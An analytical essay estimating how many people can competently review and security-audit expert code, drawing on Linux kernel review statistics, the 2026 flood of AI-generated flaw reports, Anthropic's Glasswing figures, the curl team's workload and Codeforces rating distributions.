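Even a ratio of two may exaggerate the lasting differences between people. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), Bill Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute examined data from the institute's programming courses and found that most of the differences came from a few very low performances. According to a summary in Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball*, the same person's productivity also varied widely from day to day.

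If an experiment times each person only once, we can't tell a slow programmer from a good one having a bad day. If good and bad days accounted for half the variance in the two-to-one example (on a logarithmic scale), averaging each person's results over many tasks would reduce the ratio between the halves to about 1.6.

All these figures measure how productive people are or how long they take, which is a poor guide to how well they review code. A programmer has to keep going until the program works, but a reviewer can stop at any time and approve the change. Prechelt found that reviewing times varied relatively little between people, and suggested that differences in ability show up in the quality of a review instead. Some experiments also recommended a reading speed, which would have narrowed the differences in time. Contest ratings are similarly weak evidence, because they reward writing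 correct solutions quickly rather than finding faults in other people's code.

### When more reviewers help

A project could use several reviewers if no single one is reliable. If each of n reviewers independently has probability p of finding a given fault, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the 2021 experiment, a reviewer given no warning had a 21% chance of finding the unchecked quantity. If ten such reviewers worked independently, at least one would find it about 91% of the time. By this calculation, a project could make up for a shortage of experts by adding ordinary reviewers.

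The calculation works if the project picks each reviewer at random from a large and varied population. Real projects tend to pick people who work together and often know the same things. Suppose that 32% of developers know a fact needed to find the fault, and that those who know it find the fault two times in three. A randomly chosen developer then finds the fault 21% of the time. Now suppose that the reviewers all come from one team, and that either everyone on a team knows the fact or nobody does.

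| Number of reviewers | Chosen at random from all developers | All from one team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 38% | 28% |
| 5 | 70% | 32% |
| 10 | 91% | 32% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 32% |

At most 32% of teams find the fault, because the other 68% lack the knowledge needed to find it, however many members read the code. Such a team would do much better if it added one person with that knowledge, because that person alone would find the fault 67% of the time.

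The example is simpler than reality. The 32% is the share of participants who found the unchecked quantity before or after the warning. More of the others said they missed it because of inattention than because they lacked knowledge. Extra reviewers can help with inattention, because different people are likely to lose concentration at different points.

AI reviewers can also share a gap in knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a program that estimated interest rates between known values with a method that breaks a convention in finance. Nothing in the code indicated the convention. Five AI reviews all raised a different concern and called the method correct.

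Research on real projects hasn't settled how much extra reviewers help. Braz and colleagues cite several studies that linked more reviews and reviewers to more secure software, and one on the Chromium web browser with contradictory results. Such studies are hard to interpret because projects may assign more reviewers to riskier changes, which would make extra reviewers look less useful than they are.

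### Is there a separate class of experts?

Of the 117 people told to look for security problems in the 2022 experiment, about 36% found both faults, 36% found one and 28% found neither. If reviewers were split into one group that finds nearly everything and another that finds very little, few people would have found exactly one. For common faults in ordinary code, a continuous spread of ability fits these results better than a distinct top tier.

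However, the 2013, 2021 and 2022 experiments had 326 participants in total, so they could easily have missed a very small elite. If one developer in a thousand belonged to it, a random sample of that size would include none of them about 72% of the time. The participants also weren't a random sample, and the best kernel reviewers may be too busy to volunteer for an online experiment about Java code.

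Expert code probably does sharply separate people who can review it from people who can't, but who can review it depends on local knowledge, such as the registry's rule in the sensor driver example, and so differs from one piece of code to another. The evidence therefore best supports the view that general reviewing skill varies continuously, and that many small groups each have the extra knowledge needed to review particular code.

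There could still be an elite who learn an unfamiliar code base in weeks when most good reviewers need a year. They would be valuable on projects that have too few reviewers of their own. None of these experiments measured how quickly people learn to review new code. Without that measurement, there is no sound way to estimate the number of expert reviewers by multiplying a total, such as JetBrains' 20.8 million professional developers, by the share who are experts. It makes more sense to count the people who already review code on particular projects.

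## How many people review the code of the Linux kernel and similar projects?

Several hundred people probably review changes to the Linux kernel about once a week or more, but a handful of them do much of the reviewing in each part of the kernel. Nobody publishes a total, so this is an estimate from partial records. The records are better than those of most projects because kernel developers review by email in public, and the source code's history permanently stores the names of people who vouched for each change.

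### What the tags record

Whoever writes a change to the Linux kernel adds a line called a Signed-off-by tag. The maintainer of a subsystem, which is one part of the kernel such as networking or sound, adds another when accepting the change and passing it up towards Linus Torvalds. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, these extra sign-offs show the change's route to the main version. Anyone else who has read the change and is willing to vouch for it can add a Reviewed-by tag.

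Jonathan Corbet of LWN counts the review tags in each kernel release. His *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026) reports that the version released in April 2026 contained 14,251 changes from 2,362 developers, meaning people who wrote at least one accepted change. Reviewers had tagged 54% of the changes. The 14 most active reviewers gave 2,025 tags, about a fifth of the total.

A smaller group decides which changes get into the kernel. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026), which covers the previous version, also counts sign-offs by people other than a patch's author. The top 20 people gave about 47% of them. Jakub Kicinski, one of the networking maintainers, gave 991, or about 14 a day over the 70-day cycle.

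A Reviewed-by tag shows that a named person vouched for a change, but not how long they spent on it or whether they would have noticed a serious fault. In the 6.19 cycle, Charles Keepax gave 310 tags, mostly in the sound subsystem. Many of them may have been for short, repetitive edits, because another developer was reorganising the sound code at the time and contributed 459 changes.

Rankings by number of tags also favour people who review parts of the kernel that receive many small changes, because someone who spends a week checking one difficult change to memory management gets a single tag. Corbet noted that the other top reviewers for 6.19 mostly worked on drivers for particular chips and on the files that describe hardware to the kernel.

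The tags miss a lot of good reviewing too. A kernel developer who posts as krzk received about 1,000 Reviewed-by credits for versions 6.7 to 6.12, but said that only some of the work is credited in the kernel's history. Rejections leave no tag, because a rejected change never enters the kernel. For example, Eric Dumazet's objection to the faulty reference-count fix, described earlier, was the kind of review that qualified reviewers are needed for, but it added nothing to Dumazet's total.

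### Who reviews the networking code

Email archives include the rejections. Kicinski uses them to publish statistics about netdev, the networking mailing list, for each release. *More development statistics* points out that a kernel-wide top 20 can highlight only 20 of the thousands of people who work on each release. Kicinski (2023), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.7*, explained that "reviewing" in the networking statistics means replying in threads.

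The rankings put a number without a unit in brackets beside each reviewer's name. In Kicinski (2023), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 6.3*, the numbers were totals. Kicinski took part in 276 discussions and sent 453 messages in 68 days, or about 28 discussions and 47 messages a week.

Later numbers are much smaller and must be rates, probably weekly averages. Statistics from netdev (2026) for the year to March 2026 give Kicinski 30 sets of changes and 74 messages, where a set is one or more changes that the author submits together. These can't be totals for the year, because Kicinski's figures for a single ten-week cycle are almost the same, at 27 and 69. Daily averages are unlikely, because 30 sets a day would come to nearly 11,000 a year, and the project accepted only about 3,600. Weekly averages fit both these figures and the 2023 totals.

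On that reading, Kicinski reviewed 30 sets a week, Simon Horman 24, Andrew Lunn 14 and Paolo Abeni 10. These four did about half of the reviewing by the top 50. Numbers drop quickly after that:

| Sets of changes reviewed per week, on average | People |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 4 |
| 3 or more | 12 |
| 2 or more | 19 |
| About 1 or more | At least 50 |

The ranking stops at 50 names, so the last figure is a minimum. In all, 1,195 people replied to somebody during the year, most of them only occasionally.

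Kicinski also calculates a review score, which Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.1* defines as roughly the number of patches a person reviewed minus the number they posted. In that cycle Kicinski scored 769, Horman 440, Lunn 227, Abeni 170 and Dumazet, in fifth place, 73. The scores use a different scale from the weekly counts, so they are more useful for showing who reviews more patches than they post.

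Companies also have scores. Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, lists Huawei and Marvell among the largest net consumers of reviews and describes both as constantly negative. By April 2026, Kicinski was using company scores to help decide which submissions to look at first, and a negative score could delay a review by up to two days.

Reviewers also specialise within networking. Some mainly check drivers for one company's network cards, and others check the code that lets a virtual machine communicate with its host. Sabrina Dubroca reviews and maintains the encryption code. Dubroca averaged only about one set of changes a week over the year, and 34 people ranked higher, but most of them probably could not take over the encryption work at short notice.

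The people who reply are often experienced. About 47% had their first kernel change accepted at least ten years earlier, compared with 24% of the people who submitted changes. But a reply isn't necessarily a competent review. For example, the ranking of employers by reviewing gives a positive score to an entry labelled "Unknown (Spam?)".

### An estimate for the whole kernel

The tags in version 7.0 allow a rough estimate of how many people review regularly. The top 14 reviewers gave 2,025 tags, or 19.8% of the total, so the total was about 10,200. The other reviewers gave about 8,200 tags. Each of them gave at most 113, the number for the reviewer in 14th place, so there must be at least 73 of them.

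The true number is surely much higher, because few people review at that rate. If the others averaged 20 tags each, or about two a week, there would be about 420 reviewers in all, and if they averaged 10, about 830.

A second estimate comes from the kernel's networking code. At least 50 people each review about one set of networking changes a week, and the networking maintainers accept roughly a tenth of all kernel changes. If the rest of the kernel has the same ratio of reviewers to changes, about 500 people review kernel code this often. This counts some people twice, because several networking reviewers are also active in other parts of the kernel, but it leaves out networking reviewers ranked below 50th who review nearly as often.

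A reasonable estimate is therefore 400 to 800 regular reviewers, or about one in every 25,000 to 50,000 of the professional developers in JetBrains' count. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because both calculations depend on a guess about people outside the published rankings.

The count also includes only people who do review, and the number who could may be much larger. In networking, 564 of the people who replied during the year had at least ten years' experience contributing to the kernel, about eleven times the 50 known weekly reviewers. Many of the 564 may be good reviewers whose employers pay them to do something else. Others may know one driver well and little beyond it. The kernel's records also leave out engineers who work on Windows or Apple's systems and people who have stopped contributing to Linux.

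Some of the regular reviewers, on the other hand, may not be qualified reviewers, although their colleagues' trust is some evidence that they are.

### Authors are increasing faster than reviews

The number of people who write kernel changes has grown quickly since mid-2025. The first two rows below come from *Development statistics for 6.8* (Corbet, 2024) and *Some 6.16 development statistics* (Corbet, 2025). The last row is LWN's count for 7.3, as reported in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

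| Version | Released | Changes | Developers | First-time developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | March 2024 | 14,405 | 1,938 | 245 |
| 6.16 | July 2025 | 14,639 | 2,057 | 310 |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 |

The number of developers began rising before the number of changes, which reached 16,418 in version 7.2, according to BayLibre, a company that contributes to the kernel. From 6.16 to 7.3, the number of developers rose by 47% and the number of changes by 28%. Over the same period, the share of developers who were contributing for the first time rose from 15% to 27%. These newcomers may later become reviewers, but for now they need other people's time.

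The share of changes with a Reviewed-by tag fell from 56% in version 6.19 to 54% in 7.0, too small a change to mean much. The networking statistics cover a longer period and show a clearer decline. The table uses earlier netdev figures for the first two cycles and later ones for the other two. People who both posted changes and replied to others are counted in both columns.

| Cycle | Ended | People posting changes | People replying | Changes accepted per day | Changes with a review tag | Reviewed by someone at another company |
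|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | November 2025 | 469 | 412 | 21 | 64.6% | 49.9% |
| 7.0 | February 2026 | 513 | 395 | 16 | 60.3% | 47.9% |
| 7.1 | April 2026 | 577 | 492 | 24 | 53.4% | 42.9% |
| 7.2 | June 2026 | 690 | 538 | 29 | 50.8% | 39.8% |

Over these four cycles, the number of people posting changes rose by 47% and the number replying by 31%. The number of changes with a review tag grew even less, from about 13 a day in the 6.19 cycle to 15 in the 7.2 cycle (daily changes multiplied by the share with a tag). Changes without a tag doubled, from about 7 a day to 14.

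The maintainer who accepted a change will usually have looked at it, even if it has no review tag, and often records this only with a sign-off. But a second reader may catch what the maintainer missed, and a growing share of networking changes have no recorded second reader.

The extra reviewing also fell on very few people. Between the 7.0 and 7.1 cycles, the 15 most active networking reviewers together went from reviewing about 105 sets of changes a week to 154. Kicinski's count rose from 27 to 48 and Horman's from 15 to 31, which accounts for three-quarters of the increase. Lunn's and Abeni's counts hardly changed. The 7.0 cycle included the winter holidays, so part of the rise was a return to normal, but Kicinski and Horman were also well above their averages for the year.

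A reviewer who spent 50 hours a week only on reviewing 48 sets would have about an hour for each. Kicinski also does much other work, including contributing 34 changes to the networking tests in the 7.1 cycle, more than three times as many as anyone else.

### The overload of 2026

Maintainers began to complain about the volume in the spring. In March, Kicinski (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Networking for v7.0-rc3* told Torvalds that the latest batch of networking fixes was almost twice the usual size, and suspected that AI tools were helping people investigate problems and send fixes.

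By April the networking list was receiving about 150 patches on a working day. In the report for 7.1, Kicinski wrote that AI tools were making extra work for maintainers and helping newcomers produce plausible but incorrect code, a combination that was "pushing us beyond our limits". Maintainers were spending about half their time trying to disprove the findings of AI reviewers. Kicinski also thanked the people who built the tools.

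Kicinski described some of the new fixes as plausible-looking repairs to 20-year-old code that no current maintainer felt responsible for. A project can delete such code so that experts have less to understand. Linux 7.1 removed over 140,000 lines of obsolete networking drivers because of security reports made with AI, according to *Kernel 7.1* (Raman, 2026).

Reports of flaws take up expert time even when they include no fix. In May, Torvalds complained that AI-generated reports had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable. Different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools, so maintainers had to keep sorting out duplicates.

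Matters had not improved by version 7.3. Kicinski reported that the networking maintainers had merged 632 patches as fixes and another 648 for the next release, and estimated that a third to a half of those 648, or about 215 to 325 patches, were low-priority AI-driven fixes, cleanups and clarifications. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," Kicinski wrote, in a message that Vaughan-Nichols quoted. The maintainers were already using several leading AI models to help with review.

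Torvalds sounded calmer about the same release. Code and hardware definitions for AMD graphics chips made up about a third of the patch that turned version 7.2 into the first test version of 7.3, and he said that without them things looked "pretty normal". The two accounts could both be right, because doubtful patches reach maintainers like Kicinski before they reach Torvalds. Networking may also have had an unusually bad year, so its figures may overstate the pressure elsewhere in the kernel.

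Nobody has properly measured how much of the growth AI caused. The kernel has an Assisted-by tag for changes made with AI tools. Only 31 changes in version 7.0 had the tag, and Corbet thought many contributors should have used it but didn't. In version 7.2, about 5% of changes had it, or roughly 800, according to LWN figures reported by OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Some of that increase could come from contributors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. In September, Constantin (2026) noted in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that nobody had used the tag to check whether AI explained the size of that month's test version.

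The next release, version 7.4, looks larger still. Each cycle begins with a merge window, a period of about two weeks in which Torvalds accepts most of the new work. The window for 7.4 brought in 19,671 commits, the most on record, according to a Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). This number may include commits that only join two lines of work, which LWN leaves out of its totals. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Torvalds suggested AI might not be the only cause. Developers expect 7.4 to be a long-term release, which receives fixes for years, so companies have a reason to get their code in now.

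### Other projects

The kernel is unusual in having hundreds of regular reviewers. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, listed about 30 committers (people who can add changes to the main version) in 2025. Other people also review PostgreSQL changes, so this number is more comparable to the number of kernel maintainers than to the number of people who give Reviewed-by tags.

Many projects depend on fewer people than that. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimated how many developers each of 133 popular GitHub projects could lose before the project was in serious trouble. The researchers identified each file's main authors from the project's history, then removed the developers who had written the most files, one at a time, until more than half of the files had no main author left. In 65% of the projects, removing one or two people was enough.

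This method can exaggerate the danger, because someone who has reviewed a file for years may know it well without having written any of it. When the researchers asked developers about the estimates for their own projects, only about half of the usable answers agreed even partly. The method also can't identify who could take over. An experienced outsider might learn a small web library in a few weeks, but would probably need much longer for the kernel's networking code.

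## How many people can audit software for security flaws?

Nobody has counted the people who can audit software, but they are a small part of the 5.5 million who work in cybersecurity. Perhaps a few hundred thousand of them regularly read source code, though this is a loose guess. Even fewer could find most of the serious flaws in expert code, and events in 2026 suggest that hardly any of them have time to spare.

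A security audit is a systematic search of existing code for flaws that an attacker could use. A code reviewer usually judges one proposed change, but an auditor may have to read a whole program that other people wrote years ago. Auditors also spend much of their time deciding which bugs matter for security, since many bugs make a program misbehave without helping an attacker.

### From 5.5 million people to a few hundred thousand

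The largest estimate comes from ISC2, an association of certified cybersecurity professionals. Its *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) estimated that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide, 0.1% more than a year earlier. It also reported a shortage of 4.8 million people, based on respondents' estimates of how many staff their organisations needed. ISC2 dropped the shortage estimate from its next study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), because respondents were now more concerned about missing skills than staff numbers.

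As with developers, the count depends on who qualifies. According to Security Magazine, everyone in ISC2's 2021 survey spent at least a quarter of their time on security, so a network administrator who spent ten hours of a 40-hour week on it could take part. The *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), produced for the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering (NCSES), noted that existing counts use a mixture of methods and definitions.

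ISC2's 2025 survey of 16,029 people shows what they mainly do:

| Main role | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Securing their own organisation's network | 62% |
| Advising clients on security strategy | 19% |
| Securing clients' networks | 12% |
| Other | 7% |

Most of this work involves choosing and running defences, managing risk and responding to attacks, which people can do well without reading source code. About half of the respondents were managers or executives. Only 2% gave their job as software developer or engineer. Another 2% were IT auditors, but they mostly check whether an organisation follows its own rules on things like passwords and access.

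If the whole workforce had the same mix of jobs as the sample, it would include about 110,000 software developers. Some people with other titles also audit code. Security engineers, consultants and analysts made up 18% of the sample. If one in ten of them regularly read source code, the total would be about 210,000, and if one in three did, it would be about 440,000.

These totals are rough because the shares who read code are guesses, and ISC2 doesn't list the job titles of about a quarter of its respondents. ISC2 also sought out decision-makers, so its survey probably has too many managers, and it may miss people who audit code but don't think of themselves as security staff, including many open-source maintainers.

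Regularly reading code for security also takes less skill than finding most of the serious flaws in it. In the experiments described earlier, more than half of the developers told to look for security problems still missed a password in a log file.

### Certificates, bounties and contests

A narrower count could start with people who hold a certificate in secure software development or in testing source code for flaws. But someone can pass the exam for a certificate without ever having found a serious flaw in a real program, and many excellent auditors have never needed one. The staff of specialist audit firms are a better group to count, since clients pay them to find flaws, but a firm's headcount includes managers and salespeople and leaves out auditors who work inside large software companies.

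In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders who report flaws in its software. Anyone can open an account on a bounty website, so the number of accounts is as poor a measure of skill as the number of GitHub users. The number of people who have been paid for a serious flaw would be a better measure, but some of them may have earned the money by testing websites from the outside, without seeing any source code.

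Public audit contests come closest to directly measuring people's ability to find security flaws. Code4rena, Sherlock and Cantina have run them for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money on a blockchain. Entrants search the code for a fixed period, and judges decide which reported flaws are real and how serious they are. People who found the same flaw usually share the reward.

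A single contest is still hard to interpret. Suppose 200 people enter and 20 of them find a serious flaw. The other 180 may include good auditors who looked for an hour and left. The pool of successful auditors is also much larger if a different 20 people succeed in each contest than if the same 20 always do. Counting the different people who find serious flaws over many contests is therefore more informative than counting entrants. Smart contracts are usually far shorter than an operating system kernel, so someone who does well in these contests might struggle with kernel code.

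AI has weakened all of these measures, because finding a flaw no longer shows that a person could have found it without AI. The work done after a flaw is found is now a better test of how much expertise is available.

### AI finds flaws faster than people can check them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Outside security firms check some of the results, and the projects' maintainers then receive reports. The company's public dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives the totals as of 2 November:

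| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went straight from Anthropic to maintainers and may include false alarms. But the two largest drops come where people have to check a possible flaw or fix a reported one. In an early update on the project, Anthropic attributed the drops to the human effort required. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

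A security company called VulnCheck reached a harsher verdict from a different Anthropic record, a ledger that lists individual findings. As Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported, VulnCheck sorted the 7,349 findings in the ledger as follows:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix marked | 4,866 |
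| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure. Between early September and early November, total findings rose by 11,813, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

The 217 fixes are almost certainly an undercount. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629, and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches. The dashboard also shows faster progress over the autumn. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that it listed 421 fixes in September, so maintainers fixed another 208 flaws by November.

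Comparing fixes with all 37,966 findings is also unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and concluded that part of it was based on a misreading. Cornelißen also noted that the public figures omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

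Even the more favourable figures show a large backlog. On 22 May the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12% by November, but maintainers fixed only about 23 a week over that period, and 4,458 reports still had no fix. At that pace they would need nearly four years to deal with them all, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates or mistakes.

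VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings checked by outside firms were real, because the ledger lists so many as duplicates or withdrawn. Duplicates don't contradict the claim, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts them as real, along with flaws that the maintainers decide not to fix. That is reasonable for measuring whether the AI is right, but less useful for measuring how much the reports help, because a maintainer gains nothing from a report of a known flaw. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months, and VulnCheck suggests that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first.

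### What happened at curl

The curl project shows how these reports affect the people who receive them. curl is a free program and library for moving data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed accounts of its security work.

Six people assess all of curl's security reports, and the role is unpaid, according to *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026). The table combines that article with figures from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*.

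| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Have ever written a change that curl accepted | 1,545 |
| Had code accepted in 2026, by 21 November | Over 200 |
| Had ten or more changes accepted in that time | 14 |
| Assess security reports | 6 |

A year earlier, in September 2025, the work was manageable. The curl security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Most reports didn't identify a real security problem, and the team quickly dismissed them.

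Some early AI-generated reports were entirely made up. Stenberg's talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include one that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened. Rejecting such reports many times a day wore the curl team down, and in February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports of flaws.

curl kept receiving reports, and their quality improved greatly. By May it was receiving more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Hundreds of reports had arrived over the previous few months, and every reporter had used AI to some extent.

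Better reports made the team's job harder. The team can easily reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but if a report is technically correct, the team has to work out what the fault could do and who it could affect. According to Stenberg's slides, this takes hours to days per report, and higher-quality reports take longer. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

Three batches of findings from 2026 show how much the team's judgement changes the count. The first comes from Stenberg's blog, around the time of *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), and the second from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The third comes from *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), about a service that Anthropic launched in October to scan open-source projects at their request.

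| Batch | Findings | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| One week's work by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 at the time |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November | 45 | 5 |

The scanning service labelled all 45 of its findings as vulnerabilities. The curl team judged 36 of them to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. It confirmed the other five as vulnerabilities and rated them low severity. The number confirmed was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

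Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. VulnCheck used an interim count of the curl reports to question Anthropic's 94.2% figure. The final count suggests that the AI is about as good at finding defects as Anthropic claims, but much worse at identifying which ones matter for security. Stenberg noted that people who report flaws also have trouble with that distinction.

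The completely wrong report is the most worrying of the 45. It had the issue backwards, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who trusted it because the other reports were mostly accurate could have made curl less safe, much like the reviewer who approves the extra line in the sensor driver.

The curl team reached a verdict on all 45 findings in less than two weeks, but these came in addition to other people's reports. In late October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described several days with about ten new reports each, or more than one and a half per team member per day. A year earlier, each member's share had been about one report every two weeks.

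Much of this work makes curl safer. The project published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, compared with 188 in its history up to May. As of May, though, it had published no high-severity vulnerabilities since October 2023. Many of the AI's findings depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, so the team can spend days on a fault that would never have hurt anyone.

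### Are auditors, maintainers or paid time in short supply?

People who can find flaws with the help of AI are no longer scarce. The curl project stopped paying for reports of flaws and then received more reports than ever, so it has no trouble getting people to search its code. This doesn't show that payment never mattered, because improvements in AI explain much of the rise.

Checking the findings takes skilled people, though perhaps fewer than you might expect from the backlog. The outside firms checked 6,376 of Anthropic's findings in about seven months, or roughly 900 a month. That would have taken about 45 people working full-time if each finding took one working day, about 23 at half a day each, and about 90 at two days each. The firms haven't published how long the checks took, but these assumptions are plausible because reports to curl have taken hours to days each to check.

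If each finding takes a day to check, about 140 people could check the 31,590 that the firms hadn't checked in a year. A few hundred thousand people may read code for security. If most of them could do this work, Anthropic and the companies that depend on the software could presumably hire 140 of them. Either far fewer people are qualified, or hardly anyone is paying qualified people to do it.

The curl reports are some evidence that qualified people are scarce, because judging a finding often takes knowledge of the particular project. In the May scan, three of the five supposed vulnerabilities were limitations already described in curl's documentation. An outside auditor could confirm the reported behavior without knowing that the developers had warned users about it. The kernel's registration rule requires the same kind of local knowledge.

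Some evidence also suggests that budgets limit hiring. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 30% of respondents blamed their team's lack of skills on being unable to find the right people, and 29% on not having the budget to hire enough people. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the recruitment company CyberSN, counted 235,786 cybersecurity job advertisements in the United States in the first nine months of the year, 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025. This fall came while AI was finding more flaws. However, the count covers every kind of security job, so demand for code auditors may have changed differently.

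Some people who know curl well enough to be invited onto its security team decline. Stenberg described the role as mostly thankless, unpaid work. Companies already pay for some of curl's development, which lets a few people work on it full-time. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg asked more companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers and spread the load.

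Money could quickly buy more hours from people who already know the code, but training new experts takes much longer. The five members of the security team besides Stenberg made their first changes to curl between five and 22 years ago. The most recent arrival, Stefan Eissing, has since written more of curl's current production code than anyone else, so a very good developer doesn't need decades to become an expert. But even five years is a long time when reports arrive every day.

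The project has tried to get more help without paying for it. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly instead of privately, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all the key maintainers felt overloaded, and that over 90% of reports in recent years had been below high severity. The policy gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users receive the fix, which Stenberg accepted as unavoidable.

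Many newcomers have responded, often with help from AI, and some take up the public reports and propose fixes. Their work also needs review. Stenberg now spends more time on other people's changes, and suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents have written. curl has limited each contributor to two open proposals.

Reports have slowed at times but haven't stopped. Eight arrived in the week to 21 November, and none turned out to be a vulnerability. Two weeks later Anthropic's service sent another 25 findings, all of low severity. The team already had 19 vulnerabilities to announce with the next release and put the new findings off until after it, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

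The tightest limit appears to be the time of maintainers and others who know a particular code base well. More money would ease this limit, at first by freeing up time for people who already know the code, and only later by training others. Outside auditors can help by removing false alarms and duplicates before a maintainer sees them, but they can't make the decisions that depend on how a project is meant to work.

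Some projects could lose that knowledge. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that programs use to encrypt their connections, have announced they will stop working on it from April 2027. Stenberg thinks a skilled new team is unlikely to appear by then. If none does, curl may drop support for the library by the summer.

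## How many top-rated competitive programmers are there, and does the rating show who can review?

In early 2024, about 700 active members of Codeforces, a leading programming contest website, had a rating of 2400 or more, and about 60 had 3000 or more. A rating that high is good evidence that someone can reason about a difficult algorithm, but much weaker evidence that they can review expert code, because contest programs are short and come with a complete description of what they must do.

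### How a contest rating works

In competitive programming, contestants have a few hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. Each problem states exactly what input the program will receive, what it must output, and how much time and memory it may use. The contest's computers run every program on hidden tests, and on Codeforces a program normally has to pass all of them to earn any points.

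Contest ratings work much like chess ratings. If two contestants have ratings A and B, the first one's expected score against the second, which here means the chance of finishing ahead, is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A contestant rated 2400 has about a 91% chance of finishing ahead of one rated 2000, because (B − A)/400 is −1, which makes the chance 1/1.1. Against someone rated 3000, the 2400-rated contestant's chance is only about 3%.

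Codeforces adds up these chances to predict where each contestant will finish. Contestants gain points if they finish higher than predicted and lose points if they finish lower. Problems have ratings on the same scale. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro*). Someone rated 2400 should therefore solve a 2000-rated problem about 91% of the time and a 3000-rated one about 3% of the time.

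### How many people reach the top titles

*2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles* (123gjweq2, 2024) counted 89,352 active users in March 2024. Active users had entered at least six contests, including at least one in the previous six months. The last column below converts the published percentages into numbers of people, with a dash where the post gave no percentage.

| Title | Minimum rating | Active users at or above it |
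|---|---|---|
| Newbie | None | 89,352 |
| Pupil | 1200 | About 40,000 |
| Specialist | 1400 | – |
| Expert | 1600 | – |
| Candidate master | 1900 | About 5,400 |
| Master | 2100 | – |
| International master | 2300 | – |
| Grandmaster | 2400 | About 700 |
| International grandmaster | 2600 | – |
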